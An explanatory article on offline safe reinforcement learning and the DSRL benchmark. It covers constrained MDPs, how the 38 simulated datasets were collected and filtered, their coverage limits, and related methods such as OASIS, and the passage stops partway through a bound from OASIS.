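# Datasets and benchmarks for offline safe reinforcement learning

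## Learning under a cost limit from recorded data

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience how to act over many steps to collect as much reward as possible. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds two restrictions. The program learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything itself, and the policy must keep a second quantity, called cost, under a stated limit. It is intended for tasks such as driving and robot control, where a bad trial can hurt someone. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the main public test bed, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which covers 38 simulated tasks.

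### A driving log

Suppose a simulated car drives through traffic to a destination, and a log records the sensor readings, the steering and acceleration, a reward and a cost at each time step. The reward measures progress along the road. The cost is 1 if the car hits something, leaves the road or speeds during that step, and 0 otherwise.

DSRL's driving tasks resemble this log. They run in *MetaDrive*, a simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) built for research on driving policies. The reward at each step is the distance the car advances along its lane plus a tenth of its speed, with speed expressed as a fraction of 80 km/h. On the last step, the reward is instead +10 for reaching the destination or −5 for crashing or driving off the road. In MetaDrive's safe-driving tasks, a collision adds a cost of 1 but does not end the drive, so one drive can accumulate many units of cost.

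Researchers using this simulator have defined cost in different ways. Li and colleagues counted collisions with vehicles, obstacles, sidewalks and buildings. *SafeDreamer* (2023) counts collisions and leaving the road. DSRL also counts speeding, and *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the same three criteria for the driving tasks. A car that speeds the whole way but stays on the road and hits nothing therefore has zero cost under the first two definitions and a high cost under the third. Speeding also brings reward and cost into conflict, because Li and colleagues' reward increases with speed, so accelerating can raise both.

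An *episode* is one complete drive, or one complete attempt at any other task. A *trajectory* τ is the step-by-step record of the states, actions, rewards and costs in one episode. The *return* R(τ) is the sum of its rewards, and the *episodic cost* C(τ) is the sum of its costs. The *cost threshold* κ is the limit that the designer sets; some papers call it the budget or the cost limit. If a car scrapes a barrier for 6 steps and speeds during 9 others, its episodic cost is 15, above a threshold of 10. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, whether a person or a program, that was driving when the log was made.

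### The objective and its average

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. A CMDP adds a cost function, which in DSRL is never negative. Liu and colleagues state the problem as

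$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[C(\tau)\right]\le\kappa .$$

Here π is the policy, and E is the average over the trajectories that π would produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average episodic cost is at most κ.

Both terms are averages over episodes. Traffic and road layout vary from one drive to the next, so the cost does too. With a threshold of 10, a policy that incurs a cost of 8 on every drive satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that incurs no cost on nine drives out of ten and a cost of 80 on the tenth, because its average is also 8. The objective does not distinguish between the two policies, although the difference might matter to a passenger.

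The sums here are undiscounted, so a collision counts the same whenever it happens. Much of the literature discounts costs, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step that passes, as *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) does. With a factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 would count less than a hundredth as much as one at the start. A limit on discounted cost is therefore a different requirement from the same numerical limit on episodic cost.

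One could avoid the constraint by subtracting a fixed multiple of cost from the reward, but the multiple is hard to choose. If it is too small, the best policy accepts collisions to gain speed, and if it is too large, the best policy hardly moves. Li and colleagues compared this approach with a constrained one, using learners that could practise in the simulator. A version of the SAC algorithm that treated cost as negative reward performed best on the driving task but often violated safety. A second version, which adjusted the weight on cost during training to meet a threshold, reached lower cumulative cost.

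The CMDP is much older than these experiments. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* traces it to work by Kallenberg, Ross and Altman between 1983 and 1999. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived an update rule that in theory improves the return and respects the constraints at every step. It then used an approximation of that rule to train neural network policies with thousands of parameters, which in practice satisfied their constraints only approximately.

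### Why learn from logs

Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning the program repeatedly acts, observes the result and updates its policy. Early policies are poor, and a poor policy crashes on a real road. Online methods for CMDPs still have this problem because they adjust the weight on cost to the current policy's observed risk, which requires running the policy and counting its violations. Liu and colleagues therefore consider exploring unknown actions on real roads unfeasible.

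The case for learning from recorded data is even clearer in medicine. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with a fully trained policy, and that using a partly trained one is out of the question. But hospitals have treatment histories, in which the physician's decisions are the actions. The paper also gives a reason to use recorded data that is unrelated to danger. A kitchen robot could reuse everything it has recorded, and learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from earlier attempts at soups that contained one or the other.

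Li and colleagues also tried offline learning on their driving task. They trained two methods on 36,000 steps of human driving with a success rate of 97%. They could describe the training as entirely safe because no learner drove during it and any collisions in the data had already happened.

### Why offline learning is hard

A log records only the outcomes of the actions taken. If every driver in the data stayed behind a slow lorry, a method has to estimate what overtaking would have led to in order to do better than those drivers. Levine and colleagues call such questions counterfactual queries. They attribute the difficulty of answering them to *distribution shift*, the mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those that arise when the learned policy is used.

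Small mismatches can compound. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a favourable case, in which every state in the data comes with the correct action and the program only has to copy it. If ε is the copying error rate on states like those in the data and H is the number of steps in an episode, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner could also collect new states with its own policy and obtain the correct actions for them, the bound would grow with Hε. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the two terms are 100 and 0.1. These are worst-case figures and many tasks produce fewer mistakes, but the mechanism is general. One mistake takes the car to a position that no driver in the log was ever in, where the low error rate no longer applies, and the car may go on making mistakes until the episode ends.

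The way many methods estimate value also causes trouble. They train a function Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The training target is the reward observed at this step plus the function's own prediction for the next state and the action the new policy would take there. If that action is absent from the data, no observed outcome constrains the prediction. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting error extrapolation error. Predictions for unfamiliar actions can be too high or too low, but the policy picks the action with the highest prediction, so it tends to pick overestimates. An online learner would try the action, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action, so the overestimate goes uncorrected.

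Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well a standard algorithm, DDPG, learns from data it did not collect, using a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment they trained two DDPG learners at the same time on identical data, but only one of them acted to generate that data. The other learner did clearly worse in every trial. In another experiment the data came from a trained expert, but the learner soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task. They proposed keeping the policy close to actions that appear in the data, and some of the methods tested on DSRL build on this idea.

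### Why errors in predicted cost matter more near the threshold

A method that has to respect a cost limit must predict both future cost and future reward from the same incomplete log. The learned function that predicts cost is called a *cost critic*. Its errors have a different effect from errors in predicted reward, because the method compares predicted cost with a fixed limit.

An invented example with κ = 10 shows the difference. Four driving policies are available, with these true averages:

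| Policy | Return | Episodic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 120 | 12 |
| Steady | 100 | 8 |
| Relaxed | 98 | 8 |
| Crawling | 20 | 0 |

With perfect predictions, the method selects Steady, the best of the three policies within the limit. If the predicted return of Relaxed is 3 too high, the method selects Relaxed instead and loses 2 points of return. An error of 30 would lead to the same choice and the same loss. But if the predicted cost of Fast is 3 too low, Fast passes the test with a predicted cost of 9, and the method selects this unsafe policy because it has the highest predicted return. If all four cost predictions are 3 too high, only Crawling passes, and the return falls from 100 to 20.

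If every predicted return is within e of the truth, the selected policy's return is at most 2e below that of the best permitted policy. The same accuracy in cost predictions ensures that the selected policy exceeds the limit by at most e, but even a small excess violates the constraint. Overestimating costs can also rule out good policies, and the resulting loss in return has no relation to e. More risk usually brings more reward, so the best policies under a CMDP are often close to the limit, and the method tends to search where cost errors matter. The search also favours policies whose cost the critic underestimates, because they are more likely to appear to meet the limit.

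Liu and colleagues argue that biased cost estimates explain why several methods in their benchmark swung between taking too much risk and being too cautious. Small biases in value estimates rarely affect the outcome of ordinary offline learning, they say, but under a cost limit, underestimating cost removes the penalty for risk, while overestimating it makes the policy too cautious. The scores fit this explanation, but they could also reflect other weaknesses of the methods.

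### From D4RL to DSRL

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) gave offline learning shared test data. It released fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, each paired with a simulator in which researchers could run the finished policy. Fu and colleagues would have preferred to test new policies on real systems, but such tests are hard to standardise. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's performance from data that other policies collected, but they judged it too unreliable. The tasks included mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen robot, traffic control and driving in a small town. Some of the data came from human demonstrations and hand-written controllers.

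*RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a second collection published the same year, covers 46 Atari games, simulated bodies that walk and run, and tasks that imitate difficulties of real systems such as delays and noise. It too cites the danger of letting a learner explore in power plants, hospitals or cars. But each entry in its datasets holds a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action, with no field for cost. D4RL's entries also lack one, even in its driving tasks. A designer could include a crash penalty in the reward, but researchers could not use either collection as published to test whether a method keeps a separate cost under a limit.

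Both collections also drew criticism for being unlike real applications. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticised *RL Unplugged* because all its behaviour policies came from agents trained online. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which offers over a million games of StarCraft II played mostly by human amateurs, described the earlier benchmarks as relatively small and synthetic. Fu and colleagues had themselves warned that data from trained agents can give a misleading sense of progress, because existing methods did best on such data. The warning also applies to DSRL, where most of the data come from policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulators.

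Liu and colleagues released the first version of their paper on 15 June 2023, and the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* published it in July 2024. They kept D4RL's programming interface, so that existing code would need few changes, and added a field named "costs" beside the rewards. The suite has three packages:

- **FSRL** (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning) contains online algorithms for CMDPs, among them the methods of *Constrained Policy Optimization* and *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. Liu and colleagues used it to train the policies that generated data.
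- **DSRL** holds the resulting datasets, connects them to the simulators and supplies filters that thin out or distort the data to make a task harder.
- **OSRL** (Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning) contains the offline algorithms that learn from the datasets, with scripts that run the finished policies in the simulator and score them.

Because of this division, constrained learning happens twice. FSRL's algorithms train in the simulator, where they are free to violate the constraints, and produce trajectories at many levels of cost. OSRL's algorithms train only on those trajectories and use the simulator only for evaluation. Papers often use the name DSRL for the whole benchmark. In December 2024, *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), which proposes a newer method, described the benchmark as well-established.

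## How the DSRL datasets were made

For 29 of the 38 tasks, Liu and colleagues recorded trajectories from reinforcement learning algorithms as they trained in a simulator. For the other nine, which are driving tasks, they recorded a rule-based driver model. They wanted trajectories at many levels of cost and return, so they set up the training to produce varied outcomes and then removed some of the trajectories whose outcomes came up too often.

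### Training under a moving threshold

FSRL, the library of online algorithms, contains seven methods for learning under a cost limit. Four of them are Lagrangian variants of standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO, DDPG and SAC) that would otherwise maximise return alone. A Lagrangian variant maximises return minus λ times cost, and a controller adjusts the weight λ during training. In simplified form, the controller sets

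$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big),\qquad e_k=\bar C_k-\kappa .$$

Here C̄ₖ is the average episodic cost in round k of training, κ is the threshold, and the three K's are constants that the designer chooses. This is a PID controller, which is also often used for cruise control in cars. Its terms respond to the current excess over the threshold, the excess accumulated so far, and the change in cost since the last round. If κ is 20 and the average episodic cost is 50, the excess is 30. The weight λ then rises, and the policy learns to give up some reward to avoid cost.

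DDPG and SAC can learn from both old and new episodes, but FSRL's controller updates λ using only new ones. FSRL's maintainers had found that updating λ from old episodes can hurt performance. This is probably because old episodes reflect how much risk earlier policies took.

The other three methods build the cost limit into the policy update. CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, searches for the best small change to the policy that keeps its predicted cost within the limit. FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, computes the ideal updated policy and then fits the neural network to it. CVPO (constrained variational policy optimization) also works in two stages, but it treats the problem as statistical inference and can reuse old episodes.

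The quality of the code affects the data, because an algorithm that never reduces its cost contributes no low-cost trajectories. An earlier implementation of CPO, distributed with OpenAI's Safety Gym, failed to satisfy the constraints in that benchmark. Liu and colleagues rewrote such implementations and retuned their settings, and report better safety performance in most tasks. Training also takes little compute. Most of the algorithms need about ten minutes on four processors to solve a task in which a car drives in circles.

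Once an algorithm has converged under a fixed threshold, most of its episodes have similar costs. Liu and colleagues therefore raised or lowered the threshold gradually during training. In the example above, raising κ from 20 to 80 would turn a cost 30 above the threshold into one 30 below it, so λ would fall and the policy would start taking more risk. They also varied the algorithm and its settings, then pooled the trajectories for each task.

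This works only if the policy can still change when the threshold moves. The policies sample actions from a normal distribution whose mean is set by a neural network. The standard deviation usually shrinks during training until the policy hardly tries anything new. Liu and colleagues kept the standard deviation at or above e⁻², or about 0.14. At that minimum, about a third of the actions on a steering control that runs from −1 to 1 would be more than 0.14 from the mean. The noise gave the data more variety, but it probably also caused some of the recorded cost. The same policy might have hit fewer obstacles if it had always taken its mean action.

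### The density filter

Even with a moving threshold, training produces many trajectories with nearly the same cost and return. Liu and colleagues removed the surplus with a density filter, which works on the *cost-return plot*, a scatter plot of each trajectory's episodic cost and return. They ran the filter during collection, because storing every trajectory would have used up the computer's memory, and again after pooling the data.

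The source code of FSRL contains the filter. The user sets a target number of trajectories, n, and by default the program waits until it has stored 2n. It then takes these steps:

1. It lays a grid over the cost-return plot, from the lowest to the highest recorded cost and from the lowest to the highest recorded return. Each side has √n cells, rounded up, so a target of 1,000 gives a grid of 32 by 32.
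2. It keeps one trajectory from every occupied cell.
3. It picks a cell at random from those that still have trajectories to spare and keeps one more from it. It repeats this until it has kept n.
4. It deletes the rest.

In the third step, a cell with 500 spare trajectories has the same chance of being picked as a cell with two, so the filter removes the most trajectories from the crowded cells.

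As an invented example, suppose the target is 16, so the grid is 4 by 4, and the program has stored 32 trajectories with costs from 0 to 40 and returns from 0 to 100. Each cell then spans 10 units of cost and 25 of return. A cautious policy produced 24 of the trajectories, which all fall in one cell. Each of the other eight is alone in its cell. A trajectory counts as safe if its own cost is at most the threshold κ, which is 10.

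| Cost | Return | Stored | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0–25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–10 | 25–50 | 24 | 8 |
| 0–10 | 50–75 | 1 | 1 |
| 10–40 | six cells, one trajectory each | 6 | 6 |
| **All trajectories** | | **32** | **16** |
| **Safe trajectories** | | **26 (81%)** | **10 (62.5%)** |

The filter keeps one trajectory from each of the nine occupied cells. It takes seven more from the crowded cell, the only one with any left. The share of safe trajectories falls from 81% to 62.5%, although the policies have not changed.

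The gap widens as collection continues. Suppose the cautious policy completes another 16 episodes, again without exceeding the threshold. The store is full again, and the filter cuts it back to ten safe trajectories and six unsafe ones. After 100 such refills, only six of the 1,632 trajectories produced (0.4%) have exceeded the threshold, but those six still make up 37.5% of the data.

Filtering can also raise the share of safe trajectories. If the cell with 24 trajectories had covered costs between 20 and 30, and the other eight occupied cells had held one trajectory each, the safe share would have risen from 9% to 19%. In both cases, the filter increases the share of the rarer outcomes.

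Liu and colleagues filtered the trajectories because a learner needs examples from across the plot more than thousands of copies of one outcome. They acknowledge that some of the discarded trajectories may not have been redundant. The filter compares only total cost and total return, so it treats two drives with a cost of 15 and a return of 100 as duplicates, even if one car scraped a barrier at the start and the other was speeding near the end.

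### Driver models for the MetaDrive data

In MetaDrive, the recorded car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers use to simulate ordinary drivers. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. Its parameters include the driver's preferred speed on an empty road and the gap the driver tries to keep. Liu and colleagues varied the parameters to make some drivers more aggressive than others, which served the same purpose as the moving threshold in the other tasks.

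The driver model doesn't learn, so the MetaDrive data contain none of the clumsy behaviour of a policy early in training. In this respect, they resemble the D4RL datasets collected with hand-written controllers. The variation in the data comes from the driver's settings, the surrounding traffic and the road layout.

### What incurs a cost

**Safety-Gymnasium** supplies 21 tasks, 16 of them navigation tasks in a flat arena. The robot is either Point, which turns and moves forwards or backwards, or Car, which steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds. Each robot has four tasks at two levels of difficulty:

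- In *Goal*, the robot travels to a marked spot and incurs a cost for entering danger areas, called hazards. At level 1 the arena also contains a vase, but the documentation of Safety-Gymnasium excludes it from the cost. Level 2 adds more hazards and vases, according to the description of the older Safety Gym tasks that Ecosyste.ms, a software catalogue, reproduces.
- In *Button*, the robot has to press the correct button. It incurs a cost for pressing a wrong one, entering a hazard or touching a gremlin, which is a moving object.
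- In *Push*, the robot pushes a box to a goal. Hazards incur a cost, and at level 2 so do pillars, which are fixed obstacles.
- In *Circle*, the robot earns reward for circling the centre of the arena and incurs a cost for going out of bounds. At level 1, Safety-Gymnasium marks the bounds with two walls.

The Goal, Button and Push tasks place the robot and objects at random. Some episodes begin with a clear path to the goal, so the robot can earn a high return with zero cost even if it has not learned to avoid hazards.

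In the other five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a simulated body runs, hops or swims under a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* defines the cost as 1 on every step at which the body exceeds the limit by any amount, and 0 otherwise. The limit is half the top speed that an agent reaches after training.

**Bullet-Safety-Gym** supplies eight tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" either runs along a lane or moves in a circle. The agent incurs a cost for crossing a boundary and, in the lane tasks, for exceeding a speed limit. Episodes are shorter than in Safety-Gymnasium. DSRL does not use the simulator's Gather and Reach tasks.

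**MetaDrive** provides nine tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic. The agent incurs a cost for colliding, leaving the road or speeding.

The table groups the 38 tasks. Where tasks in a group differ, it gives the range.

| Simulator and tasks | Number of tasks | Maximum steps per episode | Trajectories | Highest recorded episodic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
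| Safety-Gymnasium: Goal | 4 | 1,000 | 11,240 | 100–200 |
| Safety-Gymnasium: Button | 4 | 1,000 | 11,967 | 200–300 |
| Safety-Gymnasium: Push | 4 | 1,000 | 12,899 | 150–250 |
| Safety-Gymnasium: Circle | 4 | 500 | 4,204 | 200–400 |
| Safety-Gymnasium: Velocity | 5 | 1,000 | 11,399 | 200–300 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym: Run | 4 | 100–200 | 5,397 | 40–150 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym: Circle | 4 | 200–500 | 9,987 | 80–200 |
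| MetaDrive | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50–85 |
| **Total** | **38** | | **76,093** | |

The figures in Liu and colleagues' overview add up to 75,207 trajectories. The figure for Bullet-Safety-Gym is 886 too low, probably because it omits the dataset for the circling ball, which has exactly 886 trajectories.

The datasets differ more in total steps than in number of trajectories. The running ball's dataset has 940 trajectories of up to 100 steps each, or at most 94,000 steps. The largest, for the Car robot's level 2 Push task, has 4,407 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps each, or at most about 4.4 million steps. The same cost also means different things in different tasks. A cost of 80 could mean that the ball broke a rule during 80% of its episode, but for a running body in a Velocity task it would mean 8% of a full-length episode.

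The highest costs listed for the 38 datasets are all multiples of 5, which would be very unlikely if they were observed maximums. They are probably limits that Liu and colleagues set, since the trajectory store in FSRL, according to its documentation, accepts an upper limit on cost and rejects any trajectory above it. An agent that exceeds the speed limit throughout a Velocity episode can incur a cost of 1,000, but no trajectory in the Velocity datasets has a cost above 300. If the figures are limits, the datasets leave out the highest-cost episodes of the training runs.

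### What a record contains

Each dataset is a long list of time steps. The DSRL repository documents seven arrays, each with one entry per step:

| Array | Content |
|---|---|
| observations | What the policy could sense before acting |
| actions | What it did |
| next_observations | What it could sense afterwards |
| rewards | The reward for the step |
| costs | The cost for the step |
| terminals | Whether the episode ended early, for example because the robot fell over |
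| timeouts | Whether the episode reached its maximum length |

Each observation in a MetaDrive task has 261 numbers, and each action has two. The arrays store the trajectories end to end, so a user who wants the total cost of each episode has to split the arrays after each step marked as a terminal or a timeout.

None of the seven arrays records which algorithm produced a trajectory, how far its training had progressed or what threshold it was training under. The data also lack the probability that the behaviour policy gave each action. Some off-policy evaluation methods need that probability to give more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. DSRL users would first have to estimate it from the pooled data, which mix many policies.

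The costs array doesn't record the reason for each cost. In the driving data, a collision and a moment of speeding can have the same cost value. A user who cares more about collisions would have to infer them from the observations or generate new data.

Liu and colleagues released the datasets under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify them as long as they give credit. The DSRL and OSRL code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the FSRL code is under the MIT licence. The DSRL package downloads each dataset when a user first requests it. Installing the package also installs Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, but users have to install MetaDrive separately from a modified copy.

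The 2024 paper promises long-term maintenance and further datasets. The only release of DSRL on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is version 0.1.0, and its description lists the original 38 datasets. The collection has not grown as planned, though fixed datasets make it easier to compare papers published years apart.

### Frequencies that match no real log

The share of trajectories in a DSRL dataset that exceed a cost limit depends on how Liu and colleagues moved the threshold, how much noise they kept in the actions, where they capped the cost and how often they ran the density filter. It therefore doesn't indicate the risk of current operations, as the share of trips over the limit in a transport company's log would. Users can't restore the original frequencies, because the records don't include the number of trajectories that the filter deleted from each cell.

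A cost critic trained on DSRL may see thousands of unsafe episodes at many levels of cost, while a careful operator's log might contain only a handful, probably clustered around a few kinds of accident. Good performance on the benchmark therefore doesn't establish that a method that learns from violations could learn to avoid them from a log in which they are rare.

Except in the driving tasks, the data also come from the kind of trial and error that offline learning is meant to avoid on real roads and in hospitals. A human supervisor or a system that blocks unsafe actions could make online training less dangerous, but *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this could be expensive because many algorithms need a great deal of training. The driver models are closer to what an operator could run, though no operator would deliberately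 use the most aggressive settings on the road.

The procedure suits a test bed because simulated crashes hurt no one, and a dataset with many levels of cost lets researchers test the same method under several thresholds. DSRL's filters can also remove trajectories to imitate a more cautious or reckless source, but the remaining trajectories still come from the same pool of simulated behaviour.

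## What the datasets cover and what they leave out

How much a method can learn from a dataset depends on the dataset's *coverage*, meaning how much of the relevant safe and unsafe behaviour it contains. Liu and colleagues judge coverage with the cost-return plot, and their density filter spreads the trajectories across it. But a wide range of costs and returns can still come from a narrow range of behaviour.

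### How to read a cost-return plot

Cost is on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical, so the best trajectories are in the upper left. A vertical line at the cost threshold κ separates the trajectories within the threshold from those above it. The upper edge of the points, which Liu and colleagues call the reward frontier, shows the highest recorded return at each cost.

Changing the cost threshold changes the learning problem without changing the data. Liu and colleagues train and test each method under three thresholds. At the lowest, few trajectories are safe and many unsafe ones have high returns. At the highest, many trajectories are safe and few unsafe ones have high returns. In the dataset for Bullet-Safety-Gym's running car, the highest recorded cost is 40, which is also the highest threshold for that task, so no episode in the dataset exceeds the limit at that setting.

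Two trajectories at different points on the plot must differ in some way, but the difference may be small, so the wide spread of points that Liu and colleagues take as a sign of diversity can come from only a few behaviors. Suppose a simulated runner earns its speed as reward at each step, the speed limit is 3, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The runner either jogs at speed 2 or sprints at speed 4. An episode of jogging has a return of 2,000 and a cost of 0. Replacing a jogging step with a sprinting step adds 2 to the return and 1 to the cost, so an episode with 300 sprinting steps has a return of 2,600 and a cost of 300. By varying the number of sprinting steps, the runner can produce points all along a line across the plot, even though the dataset contains only two speeds. The best safe policy would run at just under 3 the whole time, for a return of almost 3,000 and a cost of 0, but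 the dataset contains no steps at that speed.

Conversely, trajectories at the same point on the plot can have little in common, like the two drives that the density filter would treat as duplicates. A learner could benefit from both, even though the second adds no new point to the plot.

Liu and colleagues state that their selection keeps enough variety to solve the tasks. Readers can't confirm this from the plot, which doesn't show states or actions. A direct check would compare the recorded states and actions with those of a good safe policy, but users need the dataset to train such a policy in the first place.

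### Risk that pays and luck that looks like skill

In the Velocity and Bullet-Safety-Gym datasets, the reward frontier rises with cost. A runner covers more ground by speeding, so higher cost comes with higher return. These tasks are largely deterministic, with little randomness in where an episode starts or what an action does, so a trajectory's place on the plot mostly reflects how the policy behaved. Most of the MetaDrive datasets also have a rising frontier, although their traffic and road layouts vary at random.

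The plots for the Goal, Button and Push tasks show no such clear trend. The contrast is easier to see in figures from a later study, *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), which selected two groups of trajectories from six DSRL datasets. Both groups had returns in the upper half of the scale, but one came from the bottom quarter of the cost scale and the other from the top quarter.

| Task | Mean cost, low-cost group | Mean cost, high-cost group | Mean return, low-cost group | Mean return, high-cost group | Difference in return |
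|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, Velocity | 10 | 167 | 129 | 210 | +63% |
| Ant, Velocity | 16 | 221 | 1,865 | 2,865 | +54% |
| Point, Circle level 2 | 12 | 255 | 39.2 | 50.2 | +28% |
| Walker2d, Velocity | 12 | 325 | 2,502 | 2,941 | +18% |
| Point, Button level 1 | 12 | 174 | 27.7 | 30.1 | +9% |
| Point, Goal level 1 | 12 | 88 | 22.7 | 23.0 | +1% |

In the Goal task, the high-cost trajectories had over seven times the cost of the others and only 1% more reward. The Walker2d row calls for caution because its mean cost of 325 is above the maximum of 300 that Liu and colleagues list for that dataset.

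In the Goal task, Liu and colleagues report a clear trade-off when each policy they trained to collect the data is averaged over many episodes: policies that take more risk earn more reward. The trade-off isn't visible in the plot because the layout of the arena affects single episodes so much. Some points in the upper left are there because the robot happened to start with a clear path to the goal.

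Copying such lucky trajectories does not necessarily produce a safe policy. In this invented example, half of all layouts have a clear path, half have a hazard in the way, and the threshold is 10.

| Policy | Layout | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Clear | 20 | 0 |
| Straight | Blocked | 20 | 50 |
| Careful | Clear | 18 | 0 |
| Careful | Blocked | 14 | 4 |

On average, Straight has a cost of 25 and breaks the limit, while Careful has a cost of 2. But the best points on the plot, with a return of 20 and no cost, all come from Straight. Those trajectories had no hazard in their path, so a learner that copies only them has no example of what to do if its sensors detect one. If it keeps going straight, its average cost will be 25, even though every trajectory it copied had a cost of zero.

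Copying every trajectory within the limit is less dangerous here because the selection then includes Careful's detours around hazards, but it leads to a lower return. DSRL's results are consistent with this. Policies that copied all the safe trajectories stayed within the limit on average in 11 of the 12 Goal, Button and Push tasks, mostly with low returns. But in two other tasks, this approach led to costs more than three times the limit. The danger from luck is greatest for methods that look for trajectories with both a high return and a low cost, which is a natural goal under a CMDP.

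### Making the data worse on purpose

DSRL includes three filters with which a user can alter a dataset before training:

- The first changes the amount of data by keeping only a given share of the trajectories.
- The second removes every trajectory inside a chosen rectangle of the cost-return plot.
- The third adds outliers. It takes a given percentage of the high-cost trajectories and changes their records so that they appear to have a high return and a cost below the threshold.

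The same settings always produce the same dataset, so research groups can test methods on identical data. Users can also combine the filters, and Liu and colleagues count hundreds of possible datasets.

Each filter was tested on the Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and the results were averaged within each suite. The averages show general patterns but could hide opposite effects in individual tasks. Three algorithms get specific mention in the discussion of the results. BCQ-Lag adds an adjustable weight on cost to the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, which keeps the policy close to recorded actions. BCQ-Lag and CPQ (constraints penalized Q-learning) both rely on a cost critic. CDT, the method of *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, has no cost critic and predicts the next action from the preceding steps and a target return and cost.

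Most of the algorithms had higher costs when they learned from fewer trajectories. The amount of data noticeably affected the safety of BCQ-Lag and CPQ, while CDT performed well with sparse data. This would be expected if cost critics need many examples to become accurate, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The experiment is also a limited test of scarcity, because thinning out a dataset that covers the whole plot leaves a smaller dataset that still covers most of it, whereas a short real log might lack whole regions.

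To imitate datasets with missing regions, Liu and colleagues divided a plot of trajectories' returns against their costs into four quarters. They made a "tempting" dataset by removing the upper left quarter, which holds the trajectories with high returns and low costs. The remaining high-return trajectories all have high costs, so a learner has to copy those, copy safe trajectories with low returns, or combine pieces of both. They also made a "low-reward" dataset by removing the upper right quarter, where both return and cost are high.

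In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the tempting datasets usually led to policies with high returns and high costs, while the low-reward datasets tended to lower the cost. The low-reward datasets still contain all the best trajectories from the lower half of the cost range. They leave out only trajectories with high returns and high costs, which are bad examples when the cost threshold is low. Removing these made the policies safer, which suggests that the algorithms favor high-return trajectories even when their recorded costs are far above the limit.

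The tempting dataset keeps every high-cost trajectory, and the low-reward dataset keeps trajectories with low returns, so neither resembles data logged by a careful operator. Filtering out almost every trajectory above a low cost could imitate such data, but Liu and colleagues report no experiment that does this.

**False records.** In the third experiment, 0, 1, 5 or 10% of the trajectories were outliers. Several algorithms did drastically worse as the percentage rose. CPQ, for example, earned much less reward and incurred more cost in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The appendix of the 2023 version has a chart of these results that Liu and colleagues describe as a correction of the one in the main text.

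The experiment with outliers is a better test of tolerance for faulty sensors or labelling errors than of the ability to tell luck from skill. The outliers are presented as a model of luck, in which a poor policy happens to record a good result, but the filter makes them by attaching a false low cost to episodes in which the robot entered hazards. In a lucky episode of the Goal task, the robot crosses a clear arena and its recorded cost of zero is true. The mistake is to expect the same result in other arenas.

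### Filling the gaps with synthetic data

If a dataset lacks trajectories with low cost and high return, one option is to generate them. In *OASIS* (2024), Yao, Cen and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on DSRL, trained a generative model on DSRL data and used it to produce synthetic trajectories of this kind.

They start from a weakness of methods that keep the policy close to the data. If the recorded behaviour is too risky, staying close to it breaks the limit, and if it is too timid, staying close to it sacrifices reward. Yao and colleagues call this the safe dataset mismatch problem. They express it as a bound on how far the learned policy's cost can be from that of the best safe policy:

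$$\left|V_c^{\pi}-V_c^{*}\right|\le\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(D_{TV}(d_D,d^{*})+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{*}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi^{*}(\cdot|s))\big]\Big).$$

The left side is the difference in expected discounted cost between the learned policy π and the best safe policy π\*. C_max is the highest possible cost of one step, and γ is the discount factor. D_TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first distance compares the states in the dataset with the states that the best safe policy visits. The second compares the two policies' actions in the states that the best safe policy visits.

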